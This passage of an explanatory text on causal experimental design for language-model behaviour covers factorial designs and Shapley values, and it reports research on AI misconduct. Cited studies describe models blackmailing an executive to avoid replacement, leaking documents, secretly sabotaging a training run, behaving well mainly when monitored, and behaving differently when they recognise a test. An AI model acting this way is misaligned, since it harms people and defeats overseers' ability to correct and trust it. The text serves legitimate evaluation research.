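She can vary the unstated facts in the same way. For each message, she draws a firm size at random, states it under both labels, and averages the results over the sizes. Lin and colleagues use a similar procedure. They ask the simulated user about a trait under both treatments, draw one answer from the pooled replies, and state that answer under both treatments in the next round. Each simulated person then has the same trait under both treatments, but the trait can still differ between people. They caution that describing a trait in a prompt differs from statistically conditioning on it, so they expect the procedure to reduce the bias but not necessarily remove it.

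The third option is to estimate the effect of the whole text. If the company's software always writes the same line, the engineer needs to know how that line affects the assistant's responses, including through any inferences the assistant draws from it. Other wordings don't need to have the same effect. This is the right effect to estimate for a decision about the software, and comparing responses under the two labels is enough to estimate it. The result doesn't justify a claim about paying customers in general, or about customers who mention their plan in their own words.

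### Where the text appears

The whole text includes how it reaches the model. Garcia-Lorite and Merino delivered the same background for their album question in three ways: in a separate prompt before the question, in the same prompt as the question, and in an uploaded file. They ran each arrangement 300 times at a temperature of 2.0. The model named several different albums when a separate prompt said that the user was Nigerian, but it named the same album every time when that information was in the question's prompt or in a file.

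The arrangement also affected whether the model respected a stated dislike. In their earlier test with separate prompts, the model still recommended *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 2 of 50 runs after the user had said he didn't like it. With the dislike in the same prompt or in a file, it never did so in 300 runs. This evidence covers only one small model and two pieces of background, which is too little to establish which arrangement generally has the stronger effect. But it gives the engineer enough reason to put the account type exactly where the company's software puts it, for both labels. By contrast, *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that models which had learned to follow a company rule mainly when monitored still behaved this way across all seven ways of presenting the monitoring cue, from a data file to a plain sentence in the system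 prompt.

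## Which of several variables matter, and how do they combine?

Changing a variable can change the answer to every message and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose the assistant has learned to guard against impersonation by refusing a message exactly when the account type on the label differs from the plan the customer mentions. The engineer tests both labels on a set of messages, half of which mention a paid plan and half a free one. When the label is "paid", the assistant refuses the messages that mention a free plan, and when it is "free", the assistant refuses the others, so the refusal rate is 50% both times.

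Let X be the label and Z the plan mentioned, with 1 for paid and 0 for free. Y is 1 exactly when X and Z differ. If Z is a fair coin, then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Z = 0) = ½

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(Z = 1) = ½

With Z fixed at 0, the two probabilities are 1 and 0, and with Z fixed at 1, they are 0 and 1. The output therefore depends on X as strongly as possible. In a paired design, the differences would vary widely from message to message, which would show the engineer that the label matters for some of them. She would still have to discover that the plan mentioned in a message determines the direction of the label's effect.

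She could instead hold everything else at one baseline and change one variable at a time. This prevents the cancelling, but it misses variables that have an effect only in combination. Suppose the assistant resets a colleague's password only if the account is paid and the message includes an administrator's code. The engineer starts with a free account and no code. She changes the label to paid, then changes it back and adds the code. The assistant refuses both times, and she wrongly concludes that neither variable matters.

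### Main effects and interactions

To avoid both mistakes, she needs the outcome for all four combinations. Let p(x, z) be the probability of the outcome when she sets X to x and Z to z. The main effect of X is the average of its effects at the two values of Z, and the interaction is the difference between those effects:

main effect = ½ [(p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)) + (p(1, 1) − p(0, 1))]

interaction = (p(1, 1) − p(0, 1)) − (p(1, 0) − p(0, 0))

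Under the impersonation rule, the label's effect on refusals is 1 at Z = 0 and −1 at Z = 1, so the main effect is 0 and the interaction is −2. In the password example, the label's effect on getting help is 0 without the code and 1 with it, so the main effect is ½ and the interaction is 1. Swapping X and Z leaves the interaction unchanged. The main effect weights both values of Z equally, so the engineer has to reweight it if one value is more common among her customers.

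Whether two variables interact can depend on the scale. If the label "paid" raises the refusal rate from 5% to 10% for refund requests and from 40% to 80% for payroll requests, the interaction is 35 percentage points. But the label doubles the rate in both cases, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios. The difference in percentage points is more useful to the engineer because it shows how many more customers don't get help.

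Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. With runs divided equally among the four combinations, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of a main effect. Detecting a ten-point interaction therefore takes about four times as many runs as detecting a ten-point main effect.

### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the variables' values. With k variables of two values each, there are 2^k combinations, and each run provides information about every variable. In the earlier example, the engineer needed 290 runs per group to detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%. To test five variables one at a time against a shared baseline, she would need six groups of 290, or 1,740 runs. In a factorial design, 580 runs are enough for all five main effects, because each variable takes each of its two values in 290 of them. Each of the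 32 combinations then gets about 18 runs.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used a full factorial design, testing every combination of three variables with three values each. They asked for code in free form or in one of two structured data formats, JSON and XML. They gave the model no role, a developer's role or a senior Python expert's role. They also added no urgency, moderate urgency or a story about an emergency that threatened someone's job. They ran the 27 resulting prompts on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, which produced 22,140 answers.

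To measure how the variables combine, Jadhav and colleagues added the three variables' separate effects to the baseline score and subtracted this prediction from the actual score. The largest shortfall, 12.2 percentage points or 20 of the 164 problems, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency. Both GPT-4o models did worse than predicted, but the two GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern. The reasoning model o3-mini did better with structured formats than without them.

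Jadhav and colleagues call this shortfall the three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions within each pair, so a clash between JSON and the expert role alone could produce it. Written out, the quantity is

Y(all three) − Y(format) − Y(role) − Y(urgency) + 2 Y(baseline)

where each Y is the score with only the named changes. The baseline counts twice, so a few unlucky failures there make every combination look worse than predicted. Their significance tests compare combined prompts with single changes, which is a different question from whether the effects add up. The figure of 12.2 points is also the largest of 40 such estimates, so it probably exaggerates the true shortfall. Finally, prompts with more constraints are longer, as Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge, and length may account for part of the loss.

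### Fractional designs

Full designs soon become too large. As *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) points out, K variables have 2^K − 1 main effects and interactions, and classical experiments therefore seldom include more than four variables. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. For example, the engineer could test three variables with four of the eight possible prompts:

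| Account type | Monitoring notice | Marked urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Yes | Yes |
| Paid | No | No |
| Free | Yes | No |
| Free | No | Yes |

In the four prompts, each value of a variable appears equally often with each value of the other variables. But the account type is "paid" exactly when the notice and the urgency mark are both present or both absent. If the assistant ignored the account type and refused only in those cases, it would still refuse every "paid" prompt and no "free" one. Statisticians call the effect of the account type and the combined effect of the notice and urgency mark aliased, meaning that these four prompts cannot separate them, however many times they are run.

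With more variables, we can choose a fraction of the combinations that aliases main effects only with interactions among many variables, which are usually small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model in 16 of the 32 combinations, with two training runs each. This design aliases each change's main effect with the interaction of the other four changes, and each pairwise interaction with the interaction of the other three. The same arithmetic applies to context variables. The design has resolution V, which *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) recommends when only main effects and pairwise interactions matter.

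One of the changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, reduced the prediction error by 0.019 nats (a unit of information) when added alone to the baseline. But across the 16 combinations, it increased the error by 0.0018 nats on average, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043. A researcher who tested one change at a time would have chosen the gate. The combination with all five changes had the lowest error of the 16, but Sengupta did not test the other four changes without the gate, so the near-zero average doesn't show that removing it would help.

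The fraction can also miss a dependence entirely, because all 16 combinations have an odd number of changes switched on. If the result depended only on whether that number was odd or even, it would be the same in every run, and none of the five changes would appear to matter. Choosing a fraction therefore requires assuming that such a system is unlikely, which may be true.

| Two-valued variables | Combinations, one at a time | Combinations, resolution V fraction | Combinations, full factorial |
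|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 9 | 64 | 256 |
| 10 | 11 | 128 | 1,024 |

These are the minimum numbers of different prompts, and the size of the effect determines how many runs the engineer needs in total. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment on six ways of modifying feedback to hospital staff. The experiment divided 638 people among 32 of the 64 combinations, about 20 to each, but estimated every main effect by comparing roughly 319 people with 319 others. The aim was to discard ineffective modifications before a more realistic trial. The engineer can likewise screen many variables by testing a fraction of their combinations, then test every combination of the few that remain. She should keep any variable with a large pairwise interaction, even if its main effect is near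 zero, or she will discard the kind of variable that the impersonation rule contains.

### A threat, a goal conflict and blackmail

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published experiments in which 16 language models acted as an email agent called Alex at an invented company. Alex could send emails without approval. In the blackmail scenario, it learned from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair. The researchers varied whether Kyle was about to replace Alex with another model and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal that Alex had been given. They ran each model 100 times per condition. Five of the models blackmailed Kyle at these rates:

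| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | about 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0 |

The rates in the last column show that the blackmail depended on the variables the researchers changed. For Claude Opus 4, the threat alone produced most of the blackmail, and adding the goal conflict raised the rate by ten percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 18). For GPT-4.1, the threat alone had no measurable effect, but adding the conflict raised the rate by 80 points.

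We can't conclude that GPT-4.1 needed both the goal conflict and the threat, because the interaction also depends on c, a model's blackmail rate under a goal conflict alone. For GPT-4.1, the interaction is 0.80 − c. If c were 0, the two factors would have an effect only together, and if c were 0.80, the conflict would explain everything and the threat would add nothing. For Claude Opus 4, the interaction is 0.10 − c, which could be slightly positive or strongly negative.

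The main text of Anthropic's post tests a goal conflict alone on a different outcome, leaking documents. Alex had access to a military contractor's blueprints, and a supposed competitor that shared Alex's goal asked for them. GPT-4.1 leaked them in 99% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 57% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 4%. These rates show that a goal conflict can lead to harmful behaviour without any threat, but they can't take the place of c, because sending a document to someone who asks for it is a different act from threatening an executive. The main text also gives Claude Opus 4's leak rate with both factors, 96%, but not its leak rate under a threat alone.

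### What else changed with each factor

Each factor in these experiments changed several things at once. For example, in the conditions without a threat, emails stated clearly that nobody would replace the model. The measured effect of the threat is therefore the difference between threatening the model and reassuring it. An agent that read nothing about its future might behave differently than it would in either condition.

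To create a goal conflict, the researchers told the model that its main goal was to serve American interests, and added emails in which the company turned towards a global perspective. In the conditions without a conflict, they gave the model no goal, so some of the difference may come from having a strong goal, whether or not anyone opposes it. The threat also differed between the two columns that include one. When there was a goal conflict, the replacement model had the opposite goals, and otherwise it had the same priorities but performed better.

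The wording that stayed fixed may also matter. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a tester, Wyatt Walls, who linked the self-preservation result to one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other text. A discussion of the test says the line concerned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. This report is informal and gives no rates, but an experimenter could easily check it by running the test with and without the line under each combination of the other factors.

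A cleaner design would vary three things separately: whether the model has the goal, whether the company adopts the global perspective, and which replacement the emails announce (none, one with the same priorities, or one with a global focus). This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, or 19,200 runs for 16 models with 100 runs per model in each condition. The condition in which the model has the goal and the company shares it would show what the goal does without a conflict.

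Sometimes an experimenter can't change one variable without changing another. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, tested language models on short maths problems told as stories. They could change the numbers and keep the story, or change the story and keep the arithmetic, but changing the arithmetic always required a different story. They therefore measured how much the answers changed when both the story and the arithmetic changed, and how much they changed when only the story did. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how strongly the arithmetic itself affects the answers.

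### Later models

The 2025 rates do not describe current Claude models. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test. In a longer version of that post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of a general change. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models did. Kutasov and colleagues also varied the AI's name, a context variable that the blackmail experiments held fixed. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

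Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models. In a scenario where a research agent had objected to an experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training run in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. The researchers searched for scenarios that provoke such behaviour and refined them on particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

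The same work includes a crossed experiment on context variables, with figures for all four combinations that an interaction requires. Lynch and colleagues asked language models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". They varied what the prompt said about the use of the labels, how strictly it defined compliance, and whether the judge could decline to choose. This made 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions, with 90 judgements per model in each. Under the looser definition, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label at these rates:

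| | Training will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | Training will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge must choose a label | 74.4% | 3.3% |
| Judge may decline | 16.7% | at most 3.3% |

The stated use of the labels changed the error rate by 71 points when the judge had to choose, but by only 13 to 17 points when it could decline, so the interaction is 54 to 58 points. It would be different for another outcome, because the option to decline did not make the judge more accurate. With that option and the looser definition, none of the Claude judges ever returned the correct label. The 90 judgements come from only 18 transcripts, so they contain less information than 90 separate cases would.

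### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

After finding that several variables matter, the engineer may want to divide the credit for one particular output among them. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Start with none of the variables at their actual values, add them one by one, and record how much each addition changes the expected output. The Shapley value of a variable is its average contribution over all possible orders. For variable i among n variables, it is

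φᵢ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, |T|))

where T runs over all sets of the other variables, |T| is the size of T, v(T) is the expected output once the variables in T have their actual values, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output at the start.

For GPT-4.1, adding the threat to the condition with neither a threat nor a conflict contributes 0, and adding it after the conflict contributes 0.80 − c. The threat's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.40 − c/2, and the conflict's is 0.40 + c/2. If c were 0, each would receive 0.40, although neither would have any effect alone. Two independent factors that each added 0.40 would receive the same values. Shapley values therefore divide an interaction's effect among the variables involved without showing that they interacted.

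In the blackmail experiments, the condition with neither factor gives a natural starting point. When there is none, the missing variables need values from somewhere, and there are two main ways to supply them. Conditional Shapley values draw them from the cases in which the variables in T happened to have their actual values:

v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T]

Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, draw them from all cases, regardless of the values in T:

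v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)] = E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)]

Here f is the system, E is the expected value, x_T stands for the actual values of the variables in T, and X_rest for the remaining variables.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters, using a system that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The two inputs are fair bits that always agree, and both are 1 in the case to explain. Before either value is specified, the expected output is ½.

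| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | ½ | ½ |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ only) | 1 | ½ |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − ½)] = 0.5 |
| Credit to x₂ | ½ [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½ [(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0 |

The two methods differ only in v(x₂ only). If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is 1 too, but if we set x₂ to 1, we learn nothing about x₁. Conditional values therefore give half the credit to a variable that the system never uses. The ideal agent that follows the floor in the maze is such a system, with the floor as x₁ and the pill as x₂.

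### Should credit depend on inputs that never occur?

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the corresponding things in the world. To find out what the program responds to, we change some inputs and leave the others as they would have been. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Lundberg and Lee defined the values conditionally but approximated them by drawing the missing variables without conditioning. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

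They also compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear functions, and the interventional ones came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a variable's true contribution as its coefficient times its difference from its mean, which for a linear function is exactly its interventional Shapley value. Someone who prefers conditional values would reject that standard, so the experiment adds little to the argument.

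Critics object that interventional values depend on inputs the system never receives. In the example, calculating v(x₂ only) requires the output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, although the two bits are always equal. This is harmless if we know the formula. But a trained model may produce arbitrary outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data, and the credit then reflects those outputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), which compares the two kinds, cites work on calculating Shapley values on the data manifold, roughly the set of inputs that can occur.

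The objection is clearest for three systems that output x₁, x₂ and the average of the two, respectively. As long as the bits agree, all three systems give the same outputs. Conditional values assign 0.25 to each bit in all three, while interventional values assign (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). A critic can say these differences have no bearing on anything the systems have ever done. A defender of interventional values can reply that an experimenter needs to know these differences. Déletang and colleagues, for example, had to vary the floor independently of the pill in the maze to tell their two agents apart.

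Defenders of conditional values also reply that people sometimes want to know which variables carry information about the output. If the assistant refuses payroll requests and most of those requests come from firms with paid accounts, an auditor may want the account type to receive some credit, even if the assistant never reads the label. This is a legitimate question about association. But Janzing and colleagues prove that a nonzero conditional value does not imply that the system depends on the variable, so the engineer cannot use it to determine whether the assistant depends on the label.

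Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi made a different complaint, that both kinds of value can give unequal credit to variables the system treats alike. Suppose a system adds two independent numbers, each 1 or 2, and both happen to be 2. If the first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, their credits are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p equals q. Janzing and colleagues answer that the credits explain a deviation from the average, and the number that is less likely to be 2 contributes more to that deviation.

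*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind, which also counts effects that one variable has through another. This method requires a causal graph of the variables. In the example with two bits, suppose that x₂ causes x₁ in the world. Setting x₂ to 1 then makes x₁ equal to 1, so each bit receives a credit of 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so x₁ receives 0.5 and x₂ receives 0. The method avoids the impossible combination in the first case but not in the second.

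An unusual combination of values can itself affect a language model's output. Under the impersonation rule, the assistant refuses whenever the label contradicts the message. This never happens in normal use if the company's software always writes the correct label and customers always name the right plan, but it happens in half of the runs when the engineer sets the label at random. Her experiment correctly shows that the assistant depends on the label, but reporting a 50% refusal rate as if customers experienced it would be misleading.

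She can reduce this problem by reporting the refusal rate for each combination and marking those that cannot arise in normal use. A "free" label above a payroll request is rare but possible, whereas a "free" label above "I'm on the paid plan" would require a mistake by the software or the customer. She can exclude contradictory combinations when estimating how customers fare, and include them to find out what would happen if the software started mislabelling accounts.

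## How can one test whether behaviour depends on what the system believes?

An experimenter cannot write a belief into a model the way she can write "paid" in a prompt, yet some questions about AI systems concern beliefs. For example, if a model behaves well only when it recognises that someone is testing it, good test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it. "Belief" here can mean any part of the system's state that carries the information "this is a test" or "this is real" and can affect the output, so the word need not imply a mind.

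Anthropic tested whether behaviour depended on the model's belief that its situation was real, using its blackmail scenario with the threat of replacement included. The researchers told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before proceeding. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In the remaining 13.8%, it did not take a clear position.

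These percentages are 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324. The difference is 49 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 39 to 58, so chance can't explain it. But the researchers set only the notice, which was the same in all 500 runs, and the statements that the scenario was real or a test came from Claude Opus 4. The two rates are therefore conditional probabilities, P(blackmail | states "real") and P(blackmail | states "test"), like the refusal rates in the support engineer's logs.

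The 500 runs differ only in their random numbers, so any common cause of the statement and the blackmail must be something those numbers produced earlier in the run. For example, runs that begin with a remark about how conveniently the executive's affair came to light may be more likely both to contain the statement that the scenario is a test and to end without blackmail.

### A statement with no effect

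An invented model shows that the statement could be irrelevant. Let R be a hidden reading of the scenario, formed early in the run, and let C be what the model then claims. Leave out the runs with no clear claim, and suppose that:

- R is "real" in 25% of runs and "test" in the rest.
- The model claims "real" in 92% of runs with a "real" reading and in 3% of runs with a "test" reading.
- It commits blackmail in 60% of runs with a "real" reading and in 5% of runs with a "test" reading, whatever it has claimed.

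It then claims "real" in 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 25.25% of runs. The reading is also "real" in 91.1% of these runs, so the blackmail rate across all runs where it claims "real" is 0.911 × 60% + 0.089 × 5% = 55.1%.

| | Claim is "real" | Claim is "test" |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the claim | 55.1% | 6.5% |
| Set the claim | 18.75% | 18.75% |

The first row matches Anthropic's results. In the second row, someone writes the claim into the run after the model has formed its reading, and nothing changes.

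Other causal models fit the same records. If the claim alone determined the behaviour, setting it would give 55.1% and 6.5%. Possibly neither the claim nor the reading matters, and some runs start in a cautious tone that leads both to talk of tests and to restraint. Anthropic suggested that its measurements may underestimate misbehaviour in real settings, but that follows only if the reading affects the behaviour. It also warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions.

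The notice is the one genuine intervention in the experiment. With it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in at most 30% of runs, even if every uncommitted run is counted as blackmail. In the earlier runs without it, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on whether there was also a goal conflict. If the rest of the prompt was the same, adding the notice caused a large drop. Anthropic proposes that models normally assume a scenario is real, and says that the usual high rates return only when the model concludes that it is. But the 55% rate in runs where the model said the scenario was real is still far below 86%. Either some of those claims did not match how the model read the scenario, or the notice also reduced blackmail in another way, such as by making the model deliberate longer.

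Models can also become better at recognising evaluations while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

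### Three places to intervene

| Intervention | What the experimenter sets | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the prompt | Text the model reads before it starts | What the model takes its task to be, how cautious it is, how long it deliberates |
| Edit to the chain of thought | Text that appears as the model's own reasoning | How natural the reasoning is; the hidden reading may also stay as it was |
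| Change to activations or weights | Numbers inside the network | Other information stored in the same numbers, and the quality of the output |

None of these sets the belief alone.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models about a bet had a large effect on their estimates. The researchers asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the bet, and each side was the good one in half of the runs, so an unbiased model would land on the good side 50% of the time. The bias measure is 2 × (share on the good side − 0.5), which is 0 for an unbiased model and 1 for a model that always lands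 on the good side. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8.

Betley and colleagues then added a sentence before the prompt telling the model that this was an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The bias of Claude Opus 4.7 fell almost to zero, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro became negative. The researchers argue that hidden recognition of the test is therefore unlikely to have caused the bias, since the sentence would then have made no difference. This holds for a model that was already certain it was being tested, but a model with only a faint suspicion could still respond to the sentence. The sentence may also act as a warning, because it appears next to a bet that invites a biased answer. Gemini's result suggests this, because its lean towards the bad cause looks like overcorrection; losing the motive to favour the good cause should only bring the bias to zero.

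Betley and colleagues also found somewhat lower bias in runs where the model mentioned being tested. As in the Claude Opus 4 comparison, the model's own output determined which group each run fell into.

A cue can suggest a test without mentioning one. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three models 150 harmful tasks in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. One task, for example, was to forge a transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". QwQ-32B carried out 36.2% of the tasks with real names and 69.7% with invented names, and the other two models also complied more often with the invented names. But a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist would deceive hardly anyone. The invented names make the task less harmful as well as more like a test,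 so a model with no concept of a test might also comply more often.

### Editing the reasoning text

Based on the invented model, a direct test is to stop a run, write the claim into the system's reasoning, and let the run continue. Donnelly and colleagues cite two experiments of this type with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about evaluations changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights.

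The second experiment covered eight models and four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. The researchers inserted a sentence about being evaluated, either at the start of the model's reasoning or about a third of the way through. In the control runs, they inserted a sentence that was about the model's own thinking but didn't mention tests. This control is as important as the paraphrase was for prompt edits, because any inserted sentence may disturb the reasoning.

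Cohen's ω measures the change in the distribution of answers. By the usual formula, if half of the runs give one answer to a yes-or-no question, an ω of 0.06 corresponds to a change of three percentage points. Insertions a third of the way through had effects of at most 0.06 on any of the four question sets. Insertions at the start had larger effects. On the political questions, they made noncommittal answers 11.3 percentage points more common, with an ω of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the later insertion.

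The researchers take this as a sign that models settle on an answer early and mention the evaluation afterwards. That would fit the invented model, in which the claim comes after the reading and changes nothing. But a sentence at the start can also influence more of the reasoning, and it doesn't follow several paragraphs that treat the question as ordinary. The difference between the two positions can't distinguish between these explanations.

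To remove talk of evaluations, the researchers cut the reasoning just before the first sentence that mentioned one, then generated new continuations, up to 20 times, until one didn't mention a test. The effects were at most 0.12. This procedure doesn't fully set the text, because it selects among the model's own continuations. A continuation that never mentions a test may differ in other ways from the discarded ones, just as the engineer's results changed when she discarded overlong answers. Many runs reached the limit of 20 attempts, which suggests that deleting the sentence had left its cause in place.

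The small averages are less reassuring because the models seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with, which left little room for awareness to make them safer. Opposite effects also cancelled out. On the political questions, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that changed became noncommittal.

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) concluded instead that verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety. Their causal evidence came from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one safety benchmark. The other experiment also included Kimi K2.5 among its eight models, so differences between models alone do not explain the disagreement. Differences in the questions or the editing method could explain it.

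### Changing the model from inside

A language model represents text at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is trained to find a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of text, such as test questions and messages from ordinary users. Steering adds this direction to the activations or subtracts it from them while the model writes.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six models. At the best layer, each probe gave a higher "test" score to a test prompt than to a user's message in more than 70% of random pairs. But the score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 across all layers and models, and for four of the six models a random direction did as well or better. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained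 no sign of awareness of being tested.

Steering nevertheless changed what the models wrote. In the four steered models, pushing towards "test" raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A variable that rarely varies enough to matter in ordinary runs can predict nothing there and still have an effect when someone sets it. Strong steering also made some models return empty or garbled text, so some of the effects may come from activations that never arise in use. These experiments measured what the models said about tests, not whether they behaved differently.

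Abdelnabi and Salem measured how models behaved after edits to their weights. They trained a probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention evaluations, found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and shifted those rows towards or away from awareness of being evaluated. The edits changed the text as intended. On one set of prompts, QwQ-32B showed awareness in 17.7% of runs before editing, 57.9% after an edit towards awareness and 0.8% after an edit away from it. The table gives the share of harmful tasks with real names that each model then carried out.

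| Model | Edited away from awareness | Unedited | Edited towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Only Qwen3-32B did more harm when the edit suppressed its evaluation awareness, as people who worry about such awareness would expect. The other two models did more harm when the edit strengthened it. The limit on the size of the edit was five times as large away from awareness as towards it, so the Qwen3-32B result may partly reflect damage from a stronger edit. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change on two other sets of prompts, where a language model judged whether the task had been done.

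### Direct and indirect effects

An edit inside the model can change refusals by changing the belief or by disturbing something else. To distinguish these, we treat the belief as a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The indirect effect is the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest.

The key-and-door experiment of Déletang and colleagues, in which one agent skipped the key almost only when the door was open, shows how to calculate them. Let the door be the cause, the key the mediator and the reward the outcome. In an idealised version, the agent succeeds if the door is open or it has the key:

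| | Takes the key as often as when the door is open (50%) | Takes the key as often as when the door is closed (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 100% | 100% |
| Door closed | 50% | 100% |

Closing the door takes the agent from the top left cell to the bottom right one, so the total effect of closing it on success is zero. We can split this change into two steps. First, we close the door but make the agent take the key only as often as it would with an open door. Success falls from 100% to 50%, a direct effect of −50 points. Then we let the agent take the key as it normally does when the door is closed. Success returns to 100%, an indirect effect of +50 points. Someone who measured only the total effect would conclude that the door doesn't matter.

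The split between direct and indirect effects depends on the order of the steps, because the door and the key interact. If the agent's use of the key changes first, while the door is still open, both effects are zero. Researchers who report these effects therefore have to state which order they used. Alternatively, they can report a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the cause when the mediator is fixed at one value. In this example, closing the door lowers success by 100 points without the key and by nothing with it.

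Researchers can block some of the other routes, although they can't give a model a belief or withhold it, as Déletang and colleagues did with the key. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this in QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified neurons whose activation differed between sentences about being tested and the rest of the same reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their average value for the other sentences. In their main experiments, which also covered versions of a second model, the share of runs that mentioned being tested fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect on this share.

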